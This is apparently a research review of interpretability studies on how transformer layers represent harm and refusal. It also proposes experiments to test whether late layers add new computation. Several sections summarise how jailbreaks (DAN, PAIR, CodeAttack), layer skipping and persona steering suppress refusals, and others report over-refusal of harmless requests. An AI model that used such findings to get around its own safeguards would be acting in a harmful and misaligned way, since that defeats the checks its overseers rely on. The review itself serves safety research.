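Suppose the harmfulness direction is (1, 0) at every layer, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the template is (4, 3) at layer 12. The cosine between them is 0.8. If later layers then add 17 to the second coordinate, the difference becomes (4, 20) and the cosine falls to about 0.2. The harm signal is still 4, and the cosine has fallen only because the layers added a larger component in another direction. If that direction lies along the output head's rows for words such as "Sorry",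 the layers may only have turned an existing decision into output words. If it distinguishes requests that no linear probe could distinguish before, they have added a feature.

There is good reason to expect translation. At the last instruction token, the next token is always the same template marker, so subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels whatever late layers write to predict it. At the last template token, the next token opens the reply. Late layers there push towards "Sorry" for harmful requests and "Sure" for harmless ones, and this difference survives the subtraction and should increasingly dominate the refusal direction. The two directions would then separate even if the model had settled everything about the request by layer 12. The early grouping by refusal in Llama 3, a close relative of this model, also suggests that the decision is readable well before the directions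 separate.

The late separation between harmfulness and refusal follows the two concepts, not just the different positions at which the stream was read. Chua and colleagues computed another pair of directions from average states over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harmfulness they compared harmful replies with harmless ones, and for refusal they compared refusals with harmful replies. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, each direction from the prompt was still aligned with its counterpart from the reply, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. Translation would also produce the match between the refusal directions, since by layer 27 the state just before the reply already resembles states inside a written refusal.

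One result from Chua and colleagues fits less well. They measured how strongly prompts from three successful attacks lay along the two directions at layer 27, and the table shows their results for the end of the prompt.

| Prompts | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | active | active |
| Harmless requests | inactive | inactive |
| DAN, which asks the model to play a persona | active | suppressed |
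| PAIR, which rewords the request | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

If the late refusal direction represented only refusing words, the model should have refused the PAIR prompts, but it answered them. The refusal signal may have been too weak to prevent an answer, or the direction may contain something besides the opening words of the reply. The DAN and PAIR results do show that the harmfulness and refusal signals can vary independently in late layers, and Chua and colleagues report the same pattern throughout the layers where the four directions are distinct. Showing that this independence is new would require evidence that no probe could separate the two signals at layer 12. A high cosine between averages does not establish that, because even at a cosine of 0.9, a refusal direction of length 1 has a component of 0.44 perpendicular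 to the harmfulness direction, which may be enough for a probe to read.

### A longer direction in a longer stream

The refinement account also predicts that the refusal signal grows stronger after mid-depth. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the refusal direction before normalization in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It rose steadily from 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24. They interpret this as a strengthening safety signal.

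However, the residual stream also gets longer with depth, so most differences between states would grow even if the states held no more information about the request. Because of normalisation, a signal's effect depends on its size relative to the whole state. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average state length grew 3.1-fold over five sampled layers in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in a Llama base model. Those layers may not correspond to layers 8 and 24, so these figures can't correct the result directly. But the refusal direction's relative strength would be unchanged if the stream grew 3.1-fold between layers 8 and 24, and would fall by almost two-thirds if it grew 8.8-fold.

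Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made the correction themselves by computing, for every layer,

relative strength = length of the refusal direction / average length of the states

They did this for versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B that they had trained from base models. One method trained the model to imitate example answers. A second, ORPO, also trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. A third added written reasoning about whether each request was safe.

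With the first two methods, the relative strength peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and then declined, while in Qwen3-8B it peaked at layers 22 to 30. With the third method, it rose gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. In Gemma, ORPO instead produced unusually high values in late layers. So the refusal signal can grow faster than the stream well into the second half of a model, and training affects how it grows. We can't combine these numbers with those from Li and colleagues because they used a public chat model that differs from these versions.

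Even relative strength does not measure confidence, because it ignores how much requests vary. Suppose that the averages for harmful and harmless requests are 2.5 units apart at one layer, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 11% of requests. At a later layer, the averages are 7.7 units apart but the standard deviation is 4, so a halfway threshold misclassifies about 17%. The direction is about three times as long, but the groups are harder to tell apart. A measure of confidence would need to divide the distance between the averages by the spread along the direction at each layer.

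### Safety classifiers at different depths

Classification accuracy takes this spread into account. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained classifiers on states from different layers of several models and averaged their accuracy over 14 categories of harm. Accuracy varied by only about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model, compared with about 8 points between models. The earliest layer they tested in the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was layer 4, so most of the information the classifiers could use was already available there.

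Accuracy rose slightly with depth in the instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the rank correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.93. In Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct it was 0.66, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and the base version of that model showed no significant trend. A high rank correlation shows that accuracy rose consistently, but the gain from each layer to the next could be only a hundredth of a point.

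The comparison between the tuned and base versions of Qwen3.5-9B only weakly supports Uehara and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. The intervals overlap (−0.05 to 0.93 for the tuned model, −0.79 to 0.56 for the base model), so the two trends might not differ.

The small improvement with depth also doesn't rule out a new late feature, because these classifiers are more powerful than linear probes. They first pass the state through a trained feature extractor, then draw two flat boundaries and call a text safe if it lies on the correct side of both. Two boundaries are enough to read an exclusive-or directly from its inputs. If a text is unsafe when exactly one of the properties a and b holds, the conditions

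a − b < 0.5  and  b − a < 0.5

are both true for the two safe combinations, and one of them fails for each unsafe combination. A classifier of this kind would do equally well before and after a layer that computed the exclusive-or, while a linear probe would improve. Running linear probes on the same states would show whether the 3-point difference hides a larger change in linear readability.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

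Harmless requests that models tend to refuse are a harder test, because a classifier cannot rely on alarming words. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the last-token states of such requests and of harmful ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two groups looked distinct at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. This overlap seems to conflict with the slightly better classification that Uehara and colleagues found in late layers.

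The position of the token may explain the overlap. Zhao and colleagues found that states at the end of the template group by whether the model refuses, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The model refuses both harmful requests and the harmless ones it mistakes for harmful, so their states should look more alike once the refusal signal becomes strong. The two studies used the same model, and their results are consistent. The two kinds of request differ at layer 13, then become similar as the model prepares the same reply to both.

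The overlap in the plots does not prove that the distinction is gone. Chen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects the states onto the few directions along which they vary most. A difference along any other direction would not appear in the plots but could still be linearly readable. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as visual and do not claim to have measured it.

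Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on last-token activations from 100 malicious and 100 ordinary harmless requests. They used chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Qwen2.5 (7 billion each). The probes separated the two groups with high accuracy across layers. The researchers then applied the same probes to 100 harmless requests of the kind that models wrongly refuse, and the probes classified them much like the malicious ones. The researchers concluded that the models cannot effectively tell these harmless requests from malicious ones.

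The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because harmfulness and refusal nearly always coincided in the training examples, so the probes could succeed by detecting either one. Refusal is probably easier to detect at the last token. Zhao and colleagues' detector instead used the stream at the end of the instruction, and it correctly classified 79% of the wrongly refused requests in Llama 3. Training a probe on malicious and wrongly refused requests at both positions would show whether the stream lacks the distinction between them or the first probe's direction just doesn't capture it.

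Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama 3. The top tokens included "sorry" and "unfortunately" for malicious requests, and "sure" and "glad" for ordinary harmless ones. For the wrongly refused requests, both kinds of words appeared. Candidate tokens for refusing and complying can therefore be present at once, and later layers may settle the reply by re-ranking them, without computing anything new about the request.

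### Entropy along the prompt

Another way to look for signs of harm is to measure the model's uncertainty about the words of the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens at each token of a prompt, in eight layers spread evenly through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. For each layer, they measured how consistently the entropy moved in one direction from token to token. For example, if it goes from 6 bits to 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, it falls in three of the four steps, so the score is 0.75.

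Nikolenko and colleagues measured how often the score ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 69% of the way through the layers, the average over six pairs of datasets was 0.94 in Llama and Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma. The signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the depth. At the last layer, the average fell to 0.93 in Qwen and 0.57 in Gemma, and in Llama a related measure of the trend fell from 0.80 to 0.72. They suggest that preparing the output suppresses or reorganises what the middle layers represent.

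Their control experiment rules out reading this as evidence that harm becomes most readable shortly after mid-depth and then fades. When they replaced the harmless prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests, the averages dropped to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, which is worse than chance. They conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. The Llama and Gemma versions they used were also base models without chat training, so there was no trained refusal to detect.

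The control matters for the other studies too. Nikolenko and colleagues could distinguish AdvBench from UltraChat with a score of 0.97 using only the entropy trend in Llama-3.1-8B. Chua and colleagues computed their harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two datasets, so differences in prompt style could have entered both directions and made them look more alike at layer 12 than harm and refusal really are. If late layers then carry less information about style, the cosine between the directions would fall even if the model represented harm and refusal in the same way throughout. Repeating the measurement with harmful and harmless requests matched in wording would show how much of the rotation remains.

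## Do late layers still decide whether a model refuses?

A probe can usually detect whether a request is harmful by the middle layers, and in some models it can also predict whether the model will refuse. But later layers may leave this signal unused, strengthen it or override it. Researchers test this by skipping a layer or altering a hidden state during a run and measuring how often the model still refuses. If late layers only sharpen predictions already made, such changes in the second half of the model should rarely turn a refusal into an answer.

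### Skipping only late layers

Some systems save computing time by skipping layers for tokens that seem to need less processing. FlexiDepth does this in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its design also makes it a test of the late layers in dispute. It always runs the first 16 layers, and a small trained network called a router chooses which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token.

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) compared FlexiDepth with the ordinary model on five sets of harmful requests. They also trained their own system, SafeDepth, whose router can skip any of the 32 layers and was trained partly on whether complete replies were safe. The table gives the percentage of replies that WildGuard, an automatic classifier, labeled unsafe. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

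| Requests | All layers | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (direct requests) | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench (direct requests) | 3.77 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 30.21 |
| JailbreakBench Attacks | 4.50 | 41.00 | 21.00 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 | 25.25 |

FlexiDepth scored almost as well as the full model on the MMLU exam questions (65.5% against 67.0%), which fits the robustness to layer deletion described earlier. It also refused nearly all the direct requests, but with jailbreaks its unsafe responses rose at least fivefold. So the model can refuse a plainly harmful request without many of its late layers, but it needs them when the prompt makes refusing difficult.

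Li and Harris next restored all the layers that FlexiDepth skips, either while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the reply, or both. On WildJailbreak, restoring them for the prompt alone cut unsafe responses from 41.67% to 9.6%, while restoring them for the reply alone cut the rate only to 36.4%. Restoring them for both cut it to 7.6%, about the same as the ordinary model's rate, so skipping layers accounts for nearly all of the increase in unsafe responses.

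Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mainly affect the current token. The large effect of the prompt layers is compatible with this finding, because the last position of the prompt produces the first word of the reply. The experiment restored all prompt positions together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that word.

Restoring the layers for the prompt also made the model more likely to refuse in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. They fell to 7.2% when the layers ran for the reply as well.

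When Li and Harris restored a single layer for the prompt, the effect depended heavily on which layer it was. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced unsafe responses from 50.0% to 21.9%, but restoring layer 23 reduced them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. The influential layers were therefore just above the middle of the stack. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts, in which case the improvement from layer 23 would be a single response.

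### Six reversals

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Li and Harris trained a linear probe at each layer on the state at the prompt's last token. On prompts it had not seen, the layer-16 probe detected harmful intent with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.946, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer-20 probe classified the prompt as dangerous but the model still gave a harmful answer.

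They then switched one later layer on or off while the model read the prompt, and counted a reversal only if WildGuard and a second automatic judge agreed on the replies before and after the change. The starting runs already skipped some layers, so the model was presumably FlexiDepth or a similar system. Skipping a layer turned a safe refusal into harmful compliance for six combinations of prompt and layer. In one other case, running a skipped layer turned harmful compliance into a refusal.

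Skipping a layer reversed 6 of the 176 refusals that Li and Harris report, or about 3.4%, and left the other 170 unchanged. They do not state how many combinations they tested. They interpret the reversals as causal evidence that later computation determines whether the model refuses.

A few reversals could also occur just because skipping a layer disturbs close decisions. Suppose the first word of a refusal leads the first word of an answer by 5 logits for most harmful prompts, but by only 0.5 for a few. If skipping any layer shifts the gap by about 1 logit in a random direction, only the close cases can change, even if no late layer has anything to do with refusal. We can't identify the close cases from the probe's score, because a model can strongly represent a request as harmful and still give refusing and answering nearly equal logits.

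Disturbance seems the better explanation of the six reversals taken alone. A model might also plausibly grant the requests in the two published examples, which were for a fake news report and an exposé based on unverified claims. But both examples involve layers 20 or 21, close to the layers that mattered most in the restoration experiment, so the disturbance may not be entirely random. Li and Harris could check this by measuring the gap between the two first words before each skip and testing whether random changes of the same size reverse the same cases.

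Another of their experiments suggests that much of the decision is present by layer 16. They copied the layer 16 state at the last token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws into a run on a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began by saying that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how to make the repairs. Copying in a random state of the same length did not produce this opening. At least for this one pair of prompts, the state at layer 16 already contained something that the remaining layers turned into words of refusal.

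### Late layers and the wording of a refusal

A model can refuse because a request is dangerous or because it can't disclose something about itself. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied both kinds of refusal in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They compared harmful requests, and separately questions such as "What is your system prompt?", with ordinary questions. From each comparison, they selected the 250 sparse autoencoder entries whose activity differed most. They then switched off each set at one of three layers and had a language model rate the replies for compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average increase in this rating.

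| Layer | Harm entries off, harmful requests | Self-reference entries off, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the self-reference component acts from layer 9 and the harm component from layer 20. The evidence for the harm component is stronger, because its 95% confidence intervals at layers 20 and 31 exclude zero, while the self-reference component's interval at layer 20 includes zero. Khindkar and Povarova tested only three layers, so the harm component could start acting anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20, and even layer 20 is just below the middle of the model.

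The entries also differ by layer. The leading harm entries represent things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, and apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. This is consistent with late layers turning a recognised harm into the wording of a refusal.

Switching off the harm entries at layer 31 changed how the model refused. Before, it gave a formal refusal, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to all 20 harmful requests. Afterwards, it formally refused 15 and gave a softer deflection to three, often a third-person warning such as "This is a dangerous request". It did neither for the other two.

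If the model always outputs its top token, a change in confidence alone cannot replace "I" with "This" at the start of a reply, so late layers must at least re-rank the candidates. The new wording also changes what the user learns, since a warning about danger gives a reason that a bare "I cannot" does not. This still may not require a new feature, because the danger was readable in earlier layers and late layers may only affect how the model expresses it.

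In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction at layer 20 while the model responded to questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its stated reason changed. Words and phrases from safety refusals, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The layers above 20 therefore use the harm signal to choose words even when it hardly changes the decision to refuse.

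### Refusal and persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that a model computes refusal in its earlier layers, and that its persona, the character it adopts, determines in later layers whether the model expresses that refusal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28, on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. In every condition except the baseline, they shifted the model's states towards a compliant persona at layer 20. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction or removing the persona direction.

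| Condition | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona shift at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Shift, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Shift, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Shift, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Shift, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Shift, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
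| Shift, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Shift, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts on refusal at layers 20 to 22 because restoration is strong there. However, the design of their experiment largely determines this pattern. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 cancels the shift right after they make it, while removing it at layer 18 is too early to affect the shift. If they had made the shift at layer 10, removal might have worked best at layer 10.

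Removing the persona direction became less effective after layer 20, and by layer 24 it restored only about half of Llama's refusals. The layers in between must have used the shift to write something in other directions that affects whether the model refuses. These layers are in the second half of the model, so this is evidence of late processing, although it doesn't show that they do the same processing without the artificial shift.

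It is also unclear how separate persona and refusal are in this experiment. Zhong and Li found the persona direction by comparing runs in which they told the model to answer fully with runs in which they told it to withhold information or refuse, so the direction may partly represent the difference between answering and refusing. They point out that it is far from being the opposite of the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a large enough shift along the persona direction could still cancel much of the refusal signal. For example, with a cosine of −0.18, adding a vector 10 units long lowers the component along the refusal direction by 1.8 units.

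Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. After the persona shift in Llama, the automatic judges classified 56.2% of the replies as neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic. After Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at layer 14, one judge classified 98.1% of the replies as unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them. That condition may have made the replies incoherent, so its failure to restore refusal is weak evidence that refusal depends on later layers.

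### Declining to answer questions about images

Similar experiments on models that answer questions about images found the largest effects in late layers. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three such models to be cautious and abstain when the image did not clearly show the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B then declined to answer 32% of questions from the VQA-v2 dataset, all of which it had answered without the instruction.

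Entropy and the gap between the top two candidates changed similarly across layers whether or not the model abstained. So the model does not seem to abstain simply because its predictions are less certain, and late layers that only adjusted confidence would probably not produce the difference between abstaining and answering.

Gupta and Chakraborty computed the average difference at each layer between a model's hidden states when it abstains and when it answers, then subtracted that difference as the model ran. For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong answers from 5% to 10%. They conclude that the model has the visual evidence but that representations of refusal in late layers suppress the answer.

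The results on another dataset, POPE, fit this conclusion less well. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and wrong ones by 30. The answers that replaced abstentions were no better than guesses, so abstaining may have been appropriate.

When Gupta and Chakraborty changed one layer at a time, late changes reduced abstention much more than early ones in all three models. This doesn't establish that the decision to abstain arises in late layers, because some increase in the effect towards the last layer is inevitable. The state after the last layer determines the next token, so replacing an abstaining state with an answering one there would change the reply no matter which layer the decision arose in.

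The late changes may also have been larger, because Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted the full difference at each layer, and such differences often grow with depth. In Llama, for example, the length of Zhong and Li's persona direction grew from 4.9 at layer 20 to 61 at the final layer.

### Fewer layers left to repair a late change

Even changes of equal size would not be directly comparable, because an early change leaves more later layers that can compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of self-repair when they ablated one attention layer and another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair even for single attention heads on ordinary text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Self-repair also affects refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found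 refusal features that remain dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

Suppose that "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 6 logits, that an intervention reduces this lead by 10, and that each later layer restores a tenth of what is still missing. If the intervention is at layer 10 of 32, the 22 remaining layers shrink the loss to about 1 logit, and the model still refuses. If it is at layer 30, the loss is still 8.1 logits at the output, and the model answers. Both interventions reduced the lead by the same amount, but only the late one stopped the refusal. A large effect in late layers therefore does not prove that the feature arose there.

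Later layers may only appear to repair the damage when an earlier component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes the apparent repair to counterweights that already operate in the undamaged model. For example, an early component might add 10 logits to a token while a later one always subtracts 40% of that contribution, for a net effect of 6. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the token loses 6 logits rather than 10, as if later layers had repaired the other 4. In tests on four models, 68 of 81 later directions behaved proportionally like this. Under either explanation, an early component's measured effect can be much smaller than its direct contribution, which affects comparisons between layers.

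Researchers could make random changes of equal size as a control, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. As a second control, they could make the same change at several layers to see how the effect depends on depth. The table lists what each study did.

| Study | Random control | Layers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Harris | A random state, copied in at layer 16 only | Layers 17–32, restored one at a time |
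| Khindkar and Povarova | Random entries and directions, at layer 20 | Entries off at 9, 20 and 31; direction added at 20, 25, 28 and 31 |
| Zhong and Li | A random direction, removed at layer 22 | Removal at 18, 20, 22 and 24, with the shift always at 20 |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | None reported | Every layer, with changes that may grow with depth |

Some of the random controls were also too mild. The states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically accounts for only about 1/64 of a state's length. Removing it changes the state very little, whereas removing the persona direction takes away a large vector that Zhong and Li have just added. Only about 91 of the roughly 16,000 entries in Khindkar and Povarova's dictionary are active on a typical token, so if they drew their 250 random entries from the whole dictionary, only one or two would usually have been active.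 The random directions they added at layer 20 are a fairer comparison because they had the same length as the harm direction.

None of the studies made equally large random changes at both early and late layers, so they can't separate a late layer's role in refusal from its general sensitivity to disturbance. Layers may differ considerably in this sensitivity. Gemma still wrote coherent text when Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction at layer 20 at twice its natural strength, but every reply degenerated when they added it at layer 31 at one and a half times its natural strength.

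## Which experiments on a safety direction would separate the two accounts?

Better random controls would show whether a late layer has a specific role in refusal, but not whether it rescales or re-ranks existing predictions, translates an earlier decision, or computes something new. Four kinds of experiment, run on the same model and prompts, could help distinguish these possibilities. The designs are this report's own proposals, based on published methods. Only the last, patching, seems to have a direct precedent in work on refusal, and only one.

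This example uses a hypothetical chat model with 32 layers and invented results. Layer 16 counts as the middle. The state of interest is the one at the last token of the template, which the model uses to predict the first word of its reply. For simplicity, that word is always "Sorry" or "Sure", and the refusal lead is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

### Temperature matching

If late layers only adjust confidence, a single number should be able to replace them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used temperature scaling to correct classifiers whose confidence did not match their accuracy. This method leaves the network unchanged and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. They chose the T that minimized loss on held-out examples. In a 110-layer image classifier, this cut the average gap between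 confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

Temperature matching would apply the same correction to layer 16. For each prompt, the model samples its opening word, and the researcher records −log₂ of the probability that the output head, applied to layer 16, gives to that word. The researcher then fits T on some of the prompts and measures the loss on the rest. Rescaling explains this share of what the late layers achieve:

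share = (loss at layer 16 − loss after rescaling) / (loss at layer 16 − loss at the output)

Suppose the loss is 1.20 bits at layer 16, 0.95 after rescaling and 0.60 at the output. The late layers lower the loss by 0.60 bits and rescaling alone lowers it by 0.25, so rescaling explains 42% of the reduction. The strict refinement account predicts a share close to 100%. The composition account predicts a small share, because no T can move "Sorry" ahead of "Sure". *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) likewise shows that rescaling the Yes and No logits of language models that judged cause and effect changed their confidence but none of their answers.

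A share of 42% may not support refinement, even partially. With two candidates, a very large T makes any readout give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. So 0.20 of the 0.25 bits could come from reducing overconfidence, which requires no information about the decision. If a readout is equally confident about every prompt and that confidence is justified, a loss of 0.95 bits corresponds to being right about 63% of the time, and a loss of 0.60 bits to about 85%. In this example, the output head can hardly read the decision at layer 16.

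A single T can also understate rescaling, since entropy neurons change the scale by different amounts on different prompts. Fitting a separate T to each prompt would allow for this. With two candidates, some T reproduces the final distribution exactly whenever layer 16 and the output favour the same word, so only re-rankings would remain unexplained. With the full vocabulary, even the same T can change confidence by different amounts on different prompts, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A T of one half leaves the top probability of (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but raises that of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to 0.67. So a difference in how much confidence changes on two prompts is not enough to show that late layers treated them differently.

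The main confound is that the output head may not fit a middle layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) compared readouts at layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model. The acceptance rate of the predictions was at most 0.014 with the unmodified head, 0.35–0.47 with one fitted scale factor, and 0.61–0.78 with a full fitted matrix. A researcher who used only the scale factor would have credited the last improvement to later layers, although it came from a better readout of the same layer.

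Temperature matching should therefore be repeated with a tuned lens. If the lens and its own fitted T reach 0.65 bits in the invented example, translation accounts for another 0.30 bits, or 50%, leaving only 0.05 bits for anything not linearly readable at layer 16. The lens needs far more training data than a single T. When Guo and colleagues replaced T with a full matrix in the 110-layer classifier, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew to 25.5%, which they attribute to overfitting.

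A real model can open its reply in many ways, so the researcher would also have to choose which openings to compare. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models as fake-news detectors that answered with one of two letters. In the middle layers, the logit lens's top token was often an ordinary word instead of either letter. Limiting the readout to a list of refusing and complying openings avoids this problem if the list is long enough.

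The nearest precedents come from other kinds of network. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (2022) applied temperature scaling to linear probes on the middle layers of image classifiers, but it combined the probes' predictions to improve the classifier, not to explain what later layers add. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) did isolate the effect of rescaling. It compared two scores for telling a network's right answers from its wrong ones, and rescaling the logits removed about 66% of the difference between them. Both scores describe the final prediction, so the result doesn't show how predictions change across layers.

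### Probing for refusal with harm held fixed

A probe trained to predict refusal can succeed by detecting only harm. If a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones, such a probe will be right 96% of the time. It would be right only half the time on a dataset with equal numbers of harmful requests refused, harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused and harmless requests answered, so using such a dataset fixes the problem.

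Researchers could train a linear probe for refusal on the crossed set at every layer and check its accuracy separately on harmful and harmless requests. This measures how much usable information about refusal a layer holds beyond what can be inferred from harm. The refinement account predicts that the probe will be nearly as accurate at layer 16 as at the last layer. Under the composition account, accuracy should stay near chance at every token position until a late layer combines earlier features. High accuracy at the last layer would not favour either account, because the refusal lead is a linear function of the normalised final state, which a linear probe can recover directly.

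The probe might also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The table gives their results for probes that identified parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

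| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. A refusal probe could likewise seem to improve or decline with depth because the request's wording becomes easier or harder to recognise.

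Random labels for words do not suit whole requests, because each request occurs only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that could be adapted. Its probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Because states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, one control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels at all the layers studied in the main text, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Controls for refusal could group requests by topic or source dataset instead of position, since Nikolenko and colleagues found that prompt style alone can distinguish two of the usual datasets.

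These controls need held-out prompts. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training prompts, so training accuracy can't distinguish real labels from random ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that predicted whether a count was odd or even reached at least 99.97% accuracy on held-out data, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

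*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. But selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, has a known weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests indicated that it learned little by itself. The paper considers the explanation that the representation may help with the random control task too. Reporting both accuracies is therefore better than reporting only their difference. Another option, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the states, which also counts the effort of learning the probe.

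Severity is the hardest confound to remove. The harmful requests a model answers may be milder than those it refuses, so a probe could separate the two by detecting the degree of harm. A partial remedy would be to compare the same request before and after fine-tuning the model to comply. This would hold severity fixed, although the two states would come from slightly different models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, while their harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed.

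Zhao and colleagues already assembled all four groups but did not train probes with control tasks on them. Because refusal appeared later in Llama 2 than in Llama 3 and Qwen2, such probes might support different accounts in different models.

### Splitting each late write

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show whether the model uses what it detects. Researchers could find out by dividing each late write into a part along directions that were already readable at layer 16 and a part outside them. They would first train probes there for many properties, such as harm, topic and refusal, and find perpendicular unit vectors q(1), …, q(k) that span the probes' directions. A write w then splits into

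inside = Σ (q(i) · w) q(i)

outside = w − inside

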